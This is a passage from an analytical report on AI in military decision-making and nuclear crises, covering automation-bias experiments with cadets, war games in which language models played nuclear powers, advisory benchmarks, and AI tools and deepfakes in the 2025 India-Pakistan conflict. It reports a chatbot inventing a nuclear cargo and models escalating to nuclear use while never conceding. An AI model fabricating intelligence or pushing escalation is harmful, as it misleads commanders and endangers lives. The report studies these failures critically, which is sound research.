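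In Schneider's account, the analyst is responsible, but the chatbot also contributed to the failure. It let the analyst skip the reading and still produce something that looked finished. In 1993, even a careless analyst would have had to find and read some documents and write a report, might have noticed a problem while doing so, and would have left a paper trail for someone else to follow.

An accusation this unusual should have prompted more doubt from the start. Most alarms about a very rare event are false, as Petrov's was, even if the source is usually right. If one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also flags one innocent ship in 1,000, about 10 of every 11 ships it flags will be innocent.

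CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. They also said that AI tools and the safety rules for them vary across the military, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

### Shortage of time and false belief

Extra time would have helped some of these people more than others. A reviewer catches an error only if they examine the underlying evidence and that evidence reveals the error. If q is the share of cases in which the reviewer examines the evidence, and d is the chance that the evidence reveals an error, an error survives review with probability 1 − qd.

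Giving officers more targets than they can examine reduces q. If they examine the evidence for half the names on a list, and that evidence reveals four in five of the errors among them, 60 per cent of the list's errors go undetected. If the list grows until they can examine only one name in 20, 96 per cent go undetected, even though the officers are just as competent. This risk arises in the reported use of Lavender, and in Maven when staff use the time it saves to process more targets. Giving officers more time or fewer names would directly help.

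The problem at Minab also seems to have been a low d, the share of errors that the evidence exposes. Even a reviewer who opened every file would have found the school listed as a military site. If the evidence exposes only one error in ten, 90 per cent survive even when the reviewer checks everything. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to find a newer source, such as a recent photograph.

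Unlike an officer with thousands of names to approve, the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had one report and enough time to put aircraft in the air and ready a boarding team. They were already wrong about the cargo when they began to decide, and they apparently used the time to prepare the operation. A rule that gave them another six hours would have made no difference if everybody had spent those hours rereading the same report. Officials found the error when they examined the basis for the report.

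This makes slowing down a less effective guard against a false report. An officer with 20 seconds to make a life-or-death decision may notice that the time is too short, but one who has an afternoon to read a well-written report may feel properly informed even if the report is false. Consulting more people does not help much when they all rely on the same faulty source, as happened with the "F-14" label on *Vincennes*.

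### From wartime targeting to a crisis short of war

The wars in Gaza and Iran had already begun when these systems produced most of their targets, so governments had decided to use force and officers were deciding where. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, the main decision is whether to use force at all. On the night of 31 August 2020, Naravane had to consider one mountain pass, not 80 targets in an hour, and he could ring the defence minister.

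Waiting also carries different risks during a war than before one. In a war, an officer who leaves a real launcher alone may be letting it fire at friendly troops within minutes, which is a strong reason to accept some errors. Before a war, attacking the wrong target may start the fighting that both governments hope to avoid, which should make commanders willing to wait longer and demand better evidence. A high error rate in Gaza is therefore poor evidence that the same army would accept such a rate in its first strike against a nuclear-armed rival.

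Some of the weaknesses would carry over, however. Militaries prepare target files in peacetime, so an entry may be years old when it reaches a commander in the first hours of a crisis. Staff who have spent a war accepting most of the software's recommendations will bring that habit with them. An army that has cut its targeting staff cannot quickly find hundreds of experienced people to check everything twice.

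The case of the Chinese ship is the most relevant of these to a crisis, because the United States was at war with Iran but not with China. American forces were already moving quickly and looking for threats at sea when a false report led them towards the ship of another nuclear power. Wartime habits can thus affect relations with a country outside the war. The ship's slow speed probably helped, since boarding it took preparation and gave officials a last chance to check the report. If somebody had used the same report to justify a missile strike, officials might have found the error too late.

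A government that acts on a chatbot's mistake would also have trouble explaining itself. Many people in China never believed that the bombing of the Belgrade embassy was an accident, even after the United States apologized and gave a detailed account of the databases involved. A claim that a chatbot had invented a nuclear cargo could sound like an excuse, especially if sailors had died. An opponent that assumes the action was deliberate may retaliate before an investigation begins.

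AI can also damage trust in true information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. At Rechin La, a hotline message from a Chinese general gave Naravane some reason to think the tanks might stop. A commander who suspected such a message was fake would lose that reason. Doubting everything on the screen would have helped with the false report about the ship, but in another crisis it could lead an officer to ignore a genuine offer to stop.

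## Experiments on officers and on language models

An officer who accepts all of a computer's recommendations, or none of them, is dangerous in a crisis. Reports from Gaza and Iran do not show how common either fault is, because outsiders rarely know which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which ones will be wrong. Several teams have given cadets or soldiers a decision to make, offered them a machine's advice, and recorded whether they took it. Others have asked language models to play national leaders or their advisers.

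### Cadets with ten seconds to decide

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Each cadet practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether the answer was right. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds to look at each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. A careful viewer could still work out the answer in the first five. The last five were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

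After most answers, the cadet received a second opinion. The survey attributed it to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one trial in nine, the cadet was told that their team could not get through, and the first answer stood.

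The comparison group for the West Point paper came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. It gave the same task in 2022 to 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and in cities in China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues used the 702 who had attended university and were no older than 25. Among all 9,000, people who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged it better. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

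| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice that is wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rate at which people followed wrong advice was roughly twice these figures. The last row comes from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues restricted to 870 trials with wrong advice. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its estimate for cadets is fairly rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. On both measures the cadets were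 about half as likely to be misled, but the last row is the better guide to how officers respond to a wrong recommendation.

The 45 per cent figure for rejecting correct advice is more doubtful. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those trials included it. The table has 516, so it seems to count every such trial, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. The AI would have been right in about 258 of them. If all 229 cases in the table were real rejections, the cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. Yet they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so their first answers must often have matched the AI's correct advice. In many of the 229 cases, the cadet probably kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

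Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that their measure cannot distinguish participants' distrust of the system from confidence in their own first answers. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about automation bias but poor evidence about algorithm aversion.

The practice scores also complicate the comparison. The young members of the public got 52 per cent right, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take any advice. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for these scores, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly, so some of the cadets' resistance to bad advice may have come from being better at recognising aircraft. If so, officers in an army that hands such work to software may lose the skill they need to catch the software's mistakes.

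The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. Giving weight to testing is sensible as long as the description is true, but a reassuring label on a poor system could make a careful officer less careful.

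Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets were all American, while the public came from nine countries, and the cadets took the survey three years later, when many more people had used AI. Only 45 per cent of the cadets whom the course director invited completed it. They were also students with no command experience, and a wrong answer about a picture had no consequences for them.

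The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when the machine gives no advice. The cadets had no chance to reconsider in those cases, so the results could not show whether the lack of advice had reassured them. This omission is serious for warning systems, because a duty officer could make this mistake by seeing a blank screen during a real attack and ignoring other signs of it.

### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the software

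*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found that military personnel distrusted AI, although many critics of military AI had expected them to obey it. The researchers built a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

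This result is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Israeli officers who told *+972* that they approved names in about 20 seconds. Both could be accurate, because a soldier answering a survey has no queue of names and no commander asking for more targets. The experiment also compared how often people approved strikes, which does not show whether they approved the right ones. A soldier who turns down more of the software's recommendations may be avoiding mistakes or letting real targets go. The benefit of detailed explanations is similarly uncertain, because they can help a soldier find a flaw in a recommendation but may also make the software as persuasive as a colleague.

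Distrust of the software does little to limit force if it proposes far more targets than people do. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human team that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If soldiers approved 90 per cent of the team's targets and only half of the system's, they would approve 90 a year from the team and more than 9,000 from the system. Shereshevsky considers this a deeper problem than automation bias. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have held back partly because they could not find or strike everything.

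In one experiment, Australian officer cadets seem to have made little use of software labels when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets short clips as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In one set, a stranger came out of a cabin towards friendly troops, carrying either a rifle or a camera. The cadets could shoot with a mouse click, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' choices.

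The cadets made 972 decisions, on 12 clips each, so the study could have missed a small effect. They could also see the stranger for themselves, whereas Petrov could not see Montana and the officers looking at the large display on *Vincennes* could not see the airliner. People who have only the label may rely on it much more.

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of AI systems with varying features and reported how far they would trust each one in strategic decisions. They trusted a system more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left some control to humans or was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, which does not suggest uncritical trust in machines. In *Trust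 but verify* (2024), Lushenko had reported that American service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a powerful state.

These officers may one day advise a president, so their caution is encouraging. However, a survey measures what people say about AI when they have time to think, and it cannot show what they would do under the pressure of a missile warning.

The West Point experiment also made the AI relatively easy to doubt. Half of its advice was wrong, and each cadet saw at most ten pieces of advice from humans and AI combined. Consistently accurate machines are harder to doubt, partly because they deserve more trust. The important case in nuclear warning is an officer who has watched a system get everything right for two years and then sees its first serious mistake, an experience that a 12-minute survey cannot recreate.

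### Language models playing leaders

An officer's caution matters more if an AI adviser tends to recommend force. Early tests suggested that language models might do so, though the models tested are now several generations old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 work by Rivera and colleagues in which models ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In a war game between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts.

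Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games at King's College London with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better nuclear forces and the other had a much larger army. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

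On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight of these were concessions of various sizes, and another returned all forces to where they had been before the crisis. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that would push them one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident would know it was unintended.

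In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

Full nuclear war broke out three times, but only Gemini chose it, in a game where it had been told to expect an enemy first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war. That step was a final warning in one case and, in the other, a set of tactical strikes that the model described as "strictly limited to military targets".

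The 95 per cent figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne counts every action at or above the step for a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher steps are threats against the enemy's cities or homeland. A model that went straight to one of those threats would count as having used a nuclear weapon, even if it had not fired one.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it lost all four of its matches against the other models and typically went no further than deploying nuclear weapons forward. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight matches and typically escalated to threatening or preparing a strategic strike. A safety test without a deadline could therefore make a model look much more restrained than it would be with one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including one in which defeat meant the destruction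 of the government, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadline. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between models are too complex for researchers to isolate simple causes. Its alternative is to give a model the same short text many times and vary a few details, such as likely casualties or the probability of victory.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

The design of Payne's games explains at least some of the escalation. The side that chooses the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ends the game. Threats of a strategic strike gain much less territory until one side has used nuclear weapons, so both sides have a reason to use them. A side that makes a concession loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much. The models did not receive the numbers behind each action, but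 they did receive the results of every turn.

The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, backing down will cause allies to defect. In another, the enemy may launch within hours, the side that strikes first will probably survive, and failing to strike first "means certain destruction". A model that followed those instructions would probably use nuclear weapons at least occasionally.

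In Schelling's numerical example, both sides do best if neither attacks. That is impossible in Payne's game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Under its rules, Naravane would have lost ground by holding back the artillery at Rechin La if the Chinese had done something more forceful, and no hotline message could have left both sides better off.

Payne did not have people play the same games, so it is unclear whether people would have conceded more often. The complete absence of concessions is still surprising, and puzzles Payne too. But the games mainly show that these models will escalate to nuclear weapons when the rules reward escalation and the instructions encourage it. Nazir and Imtiaz go much too far in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* when they write that this research "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons that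 has held since 1945.

### Language models giving advice

Armed forces are more likely to ask a model for advice than to put it in charge of a country. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published tests of eight models as advisers. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, including 76 about how far to escalate in a crisis or war. For these 76, the model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, shuffled the order of the options and asked every question five times.

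Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version of the model in Payne's games, never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached the level of nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, but as an adviser it recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Part of this gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use one in about 28 per cent of games of that length. The scoring, the deadlines, an opponent that keeps escalating and Payne's broader definition of nuclear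 use could all help explain the rest.

The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who already favours a threat and asks up to five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that answer. A briefing that quotes only the final answer would not show how many times the officer had asked. However, an officer who asks twice in good faith and gets two different answers has a good reason to stop and think.

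Consistent advice was not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on how the prompt was worded. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States. India's rate was also among the lowest. These differences do not necessarily reflect bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, if India and Pakistan consulted the same model in the same crisis, it would probably suggest nuclear threats to Pakistan more often. When the prompt also said that the state's survival was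 at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose significantly for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

The researchers tested the models only in English. Jensen and colleagues cite a separate study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

The most important options missing from the list were asking for more information, consulting an ally and sending the other side a private message. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would advise an officer to wait for a second sensor. Recommending "No escalation" is different, because an officer can refrain from escalating without checking anything. When the researchers repeated a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics in the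 sample, models mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts, so their percentages do not show whether the models were more or less aggressive than a general's staff would be. The percentages do not cover the newest models, or a model that an army has given its own instructions and documents.

### The experiment nobody has run

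The studies of soldiers and the studies of models measure different parts of the problem. In the aircraft task, the researchers knew the right answer and could count mistakes. The nuclear scenarios had no agreed answer, and no officer was there to accept or reject the model's recommendations. A model that suggests a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers does little harm if officers always reject the suggestion, but even a rate of 1 per cent could be very dangerous if they have stopped checking.

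Multiplying the two results does not give a reliable estimate of how often a model's advice would lead to a mistaken threat. If a model wrongly recommended a threat 20 per cent of the time, and officers followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, about 1.7 per cent of cases would end in a mistaken threat. But the 8.3 per cent comes from cadets looking at pictures of aircraft wings. An officer cannot check whether a threat is wise by comparing it with a guide. A language model can also answer objections in fluent prose, which the adviser in the aircraft task could not.

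A better experiment would put serving officers through a simulated crisis lasting several hours, ideally officers who stand watch in warning centres or command troops on disputed borders. Some would work without an adviser, some with a human staff officer and some with a language model. Researchers could separate the effect of the source from that of the advice by giving two groups the same text, telling one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from a model. Another group could question a live model, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

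The alarms would need to be real in some runs and false in others. If every alarm were false, the experiment would reward officers for doing nothing and could not measure the harm caused by waiting. In some runs, the system should also give no alarm during an attack while another source provides some evidence of it, which would test for the mistake that the West Point survey left out.

Officers would also need time to get used to the machine. If it makes one error in 100 cases, an officer who sees only ten cases has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an error. The researchers would have to give each officer a long series of routine cases and then insert an error deliberately. Comparing these officers with others who had seen the machine fail earlier would show whether a good record makes people stop checking.

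During the crisis, participants should be free to do what officers have done in real ones: telephone a superior, ask for another sensor reading, ask the other side to agree to a halt, or carry out an order on a smaller scale. The researchers could record how long each participant waited before taking an irreversible step, but it would be more useful to know whether participants consulted evidence from outside the model and whether their final decision fitted the facts. Delay alone would not be enough, since the officers planning to board the Chinese ship had time and at first used it to prepare. Adding a superior who keeps asking for an answer would show how much of the participants' caution remained under pressure.

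Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 60 per cent of officers without an AI adviser check an independent source, the researchers would need about 170 officers in each group, or nearly 700 for four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 45 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. The Israeli team recruited 2,015 military personnel, so this is possible in principle. But few officers in any country do these jobs, and each would have to give up most of a day.

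Volunteers would also know that no missiles were coming. Researchers can limit volunteers' time and information, but they cannot ethically make them believe that a war has started and that they are about to die in it, as Savitsky apparently believed.

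## AI on the borders of India, Pakistan and China

The Indian army says AI helped its officers assess threats and find targets during the four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. India is also installing surveillance systems along its land borders, including the disputed one with China. Pakistan's air force has had an AI centre since 2020. China has said much less about what it has placed on its side of the border.

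Most claims about these systems come from governments and companies that benefit from them. A contract or a delivery schedule is good evidence that a system exists, but not that it works. A general's briefing is weaker evidence, and a product catalogue is weaker still.

### Contracts, briefings and catalogues

SANJAY, a surveillance network for India's land borders, is among the better-documented systems. It checks feeds from ground and aerial sensors, removes duplicates and combines the rest into a single picture of the battlefield for commanders. *Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh flags-off 'SANJAY'* (2025), a notice on the defence minister's website, gives the cost as 24 billion rupees (about $280 million) and says the army would equip all its operational brigades, divisions and corps between March and October 2025. The notice does not mention AI, and ordinary rules can remove duplicate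 sightings without it. Whether or not the system uses AI, officers see a finished picture, and a false sighting that gets through the checks can reach every headquarters at once.

Akashteer coordinates the Indian army's air defences. It merges data from several radars and gives control rooms and gun crews the same view of the sky. The defence ministry signed a contract worth about 20 billion rupees for it in March 2023. *Akashteer*, a text from India's Press Information Bureau, calls the system "automated" but never describes it as AI. South Asian Voices, an online journal of the Stimson Center in Washington, calls it "fully AI powered".

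A catalogue of 75 AI products from India's Department of Defence Production (2023) includes several tools for border troops. One is a robot that slides along a rail on a fence, detects people up to 30 metres away at night, sounds an alarm and tries to recognise their faces. A second tool identifies objects in drone video. Software for drone swarms classifies targets as friend or foe and suggests to the operator how to neutralise them, which makes it a decision support system. The catalogue also lists products with other uses, such as a personnel chatbot and a detector for animals on railway lines, and a listing does not prove that the army bought the product.

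There is less evidence about the mountain border with China. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the May conflict, said that India would deploy its AI tools along all its borders "when required". NDTV's *'AI-Enabled' Soldiers?*, an opinion article by a former India head of the arms company General Dynamics, describes AI for border surveillance as "in various stages of conceptualisation and deployment". *'Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge'* (Rana, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the army chief still listed real-time surveillance with many sensors among the army's priorities, which suggests that the network is unfinished.

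China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and *Electronic Warfare in the AI Era* (Shaw, 2026) treats this doctrine as one half of a two-front threat to India. The NDTV article says that China's army is deploying decision support systems and drone swarms, but it gives no source and does not say they are near India. Chinese officers at the passes may well have such tools, but the doctrine does not establish that they do.

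Pakistan's AI centre, CENTAIC, works on threat recognition, data fusion and jamming that adapts to enemy signals. South Asian Voices found no sign that the centre shares operational systems or live data with China. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026) reports that Pakistan's air force held an exercise in February 2026, Golden Eagle, built around AI-enabled operations with strike drones.

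### The four-day conflict

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May attacked nine sites it linked to militants. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) concludes that Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft that day. Each side then sent drones against the other. On the last night India struck targets across Pakistan, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. The fighting stopped on 10 May after American diplomacy. Neither side is known to have flown a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, a limit India had also kept at Kargil.

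Sahni described the army's use of AI at a briefing five months later. About 23 applications supplied information for a shared picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. AI tools assessed threats, summarised the previous three hours of fighting and produced maps showing where resources were most needed, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), which uses India's name for the operation. Weather forecasts helped the artillery aim at long range. Sahni said the army kept a human in the loop throughout.

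ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that the software shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, but gives no times. It also reports a 1,200 per cent increase in users over an unstated period, which means at least 12 in every 13 users were new. Petrov distrusted his computer partly because he had spent weeks fixing it, and few of these users can have had similar experience.

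The claims about air defence were bolder. The PIB says that Akashteer intercepted "every inbound projectile". *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (Bhatt, 2025) credits it with "100 per cent accuracy" and quotes a major who supervised it. The major says the system "listened, calculated and struck", which is almost the same as the PIB's wording, so the two accounts are not independent. The Stimson Center agrees that India's defences largely defeated the drones, but reports that Indian officials acknowledged some damage at four installations.

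A shared air picture can still prevent serious mistakes. In February 2019, during an earlier clash with Pakistan, Indian air defences shot down an Indian helicopter. The PIB says Akashteer makes such errors less likely, which is plausible if every crew can see where friendly aircraft are.

### Ninety-four per cent of what?

Sahni's best-known claim is that AI achieved 94 per cent accuracy. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, the software combined live feeds with 26 years of records of Pakistani radio emissions, including where each piece of equipment had moved and which unit it belonged to, to work out "where a particular machine, such as a gun or missile unit, would be located". Rediff quotes him as claiming "over 90 per cent" accuracy in tracking Pakistan's sensors and their units.

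The figure therefore concerns finding equipment, but The Tribune's headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, presented it as a success rate for attacks. A reader could conclude that 6 per cent of India's strikes hit the wrong target.

The army has not published a test method, and a high accuracy figure can be misleading. In statistics, accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right. If six in every 100 possible positions hold a gun, a program that calls every position empty is 94 per cent accurate but never finds a gun.

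A more useful program can also mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 possible positions, of which 50 are occupied, and the software is right about 94 per cent of the occupied positions and 94 per cent of the empty ones:

| | Occupied | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports a unit | 47 | 57 |
| Software reports nothing | 3 | 893 |

The software reports a unit at 104 positions, and 57 of them are empty. If the artillery fired at all 104, more than half the attacks would hit empty positions. If drone crews first checked each position and ruled out nine in ten of the empty ones, about one attack in nine would. The 94 per cent figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used on its own to predict the share of attacks that would hit empty positions.

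The claim also omits how close a location had to be to count as correct. A shell might still damage a gun if the location was off by 50 metres, but an error of five kilometres would only tell a commander which valley to watch. It is also unclear how the army knew the true locations. A drone can photograph a position after an attack, but nobody is likely to check thousands of places where the software found nothing. A gun crew that keeps its radio off may never appear in the data, and units on alert may not move as they did in peacetime.

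The 94 per cent figure does not measure the risk that a strike on a gun would harm civilians living beside it or widen the war. Either risk can make the gun a bad target, even when its location is known exactly.

Sahni's claim could affect a future crisis whether or not it is true. If Pakistani planners believe it, they may want to move or use their missiles earlier. Khan warns that AI can raise the nuclear risk in this way even when it is not connected to nuclear weapons.

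### The recording of a nuclear alert

After India struck the Nur Khan air base on 10 May, people widely shared fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, according to *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy. The article says the audio and other fakes spread panic across the region, but it does not name the commander or cite a fact-check. No public evidence shows that an Indian or Pakistani officer believed the recording or changed a decision because of it.

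According to the Stimson Center, Vice President J.D. Vance telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, on the evening of 9 May, Indian time, after American officials received alarming intelligence. If the recording appeared after the strike on Nur Khan, it cannot have caused their alarm. But it would have circulated at a bad time, because on the morning of 10 May Pakistani officials were making public statements about the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

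Other fakes are better documented. One video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee (2025) reports in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that an American forensic expert confirmed it was synthetic. The video fooled news outlets into publishing reports that they later deleted, and Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced its pictures to a broadcast from December 2024. CENJOWS (2025), a think tank linked to India's armed forces, also describes synthetic audio of the Indian army chief addressing Indian troops. A fake order to one's own side may be more dangerous than a fake announcement by the enemy, since a junior officer might obey it.

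Researchers differ in emphasis on how close the 2025 conflict came to disaster. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published by the Swedish institute SIPRI, warned that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", as quoted in The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026). But a later SIPRI report found that both sides took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional, according to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026). India's army chief said Pakistan's director of military operations raised no nuclear threat in their calls. CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, thinks officials had time to check false content in 2025 because people made much of it by hand, and expects officials to have less time in future.

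### The missile of March 2022

An accident three years earlier better shows how long officers have. On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally launched a BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at almost three times the speed of sound. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, said the next day that the air force's operations centre had detected a fast object inside India at 6.43. He said it first headed towards an Indian firing range, then turned and crossed into Pakistan. It crashed at 6.50 near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border, without killing anyone.

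The Pakistani operators had about seven minutes between detecting the missile and its impact, and less than four after it crossed the border. Their radar worked and nobody died, although Modern Diplomacy cites the accident as an example of how flawed detection systems can prove fatal. Unlike Petrov, who could doubt whether a missile existed, the operators were tracking a real one, but they could not tell from its path whether anybody had meant to fire it or what warhead it carried. India publicly admitted the accident only two days later, blaming a malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

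Pakistan had several reasons not to retaliate. Only one missile arrived, it destroyed nothing important, and no other attack followed. A ceasefire in Kashmir had held for a year. One missile also could not remove Pakistan's ability to respond later, so waiting carried little risk. However, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile and held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. If so, somebody's judgment may have mattered a great deal, but no officer has publicly described making that judgment.

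An automated system would probably have identified the missile correctly from its speed and height. It might then have classed a supersonic missile heading into Pakistan as an attack and recommended preparing a response. Although that inference would have been wrong about India's intentions, it would have been reasonable given the missile's path, and an officer who disagreed could not have pointed to a faulty sensor.

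Software could also have strengthened the case for waiting. Within seconds, it could have shown the operators that no other missiles were in the air, that Indian aircraft were behaving normally and whether the missile was heading for a base. Its effect would depend largely on whether its designers had considered accidents. India first used BrahMos missiles in combat against Pakistan in May 2025, so a program trained only on missiles known to have entered Pakistan would now have one accident and several attacks as examples. It might correctly treat the next missile as hostile, but it would have almost no basis for recognising another accident.

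### Less time or better information

Khan warns that in a rapid exchange across the border, commanders may have only seconds to verify a threat. The 2022 flight makes this believable, since a missile launched closer to its target would leave much less than seven minutes. South Asian Voices goes further, arguing that one false alarm could trigger retaliation "at machine speed" before political leaders understood what had happened. That could happen only if a government let software start an attack, or if an officer approved one almost automatically. There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan lets software start attacks, and Khan notes that neither has supported autonomous decisions on nuclear use.

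India waited 15 days after the killings at Pahalgam before it attacked, and most of the later exchanges came about a day apart, so the main political decisions in May 2025 were not made in seconds. Faster software also did not settle the most important disagreement about facts, which was whether Pakistan had sent drones on the night of 7 May. India could track the drones with its sensors, but Pakistan publicly denied sending them, and India could not use the tracking to persuade people across the border. When India attacked Pakistani air defences the next morning as a counterattack, many Pakistanis therefore saw fresh aggression.

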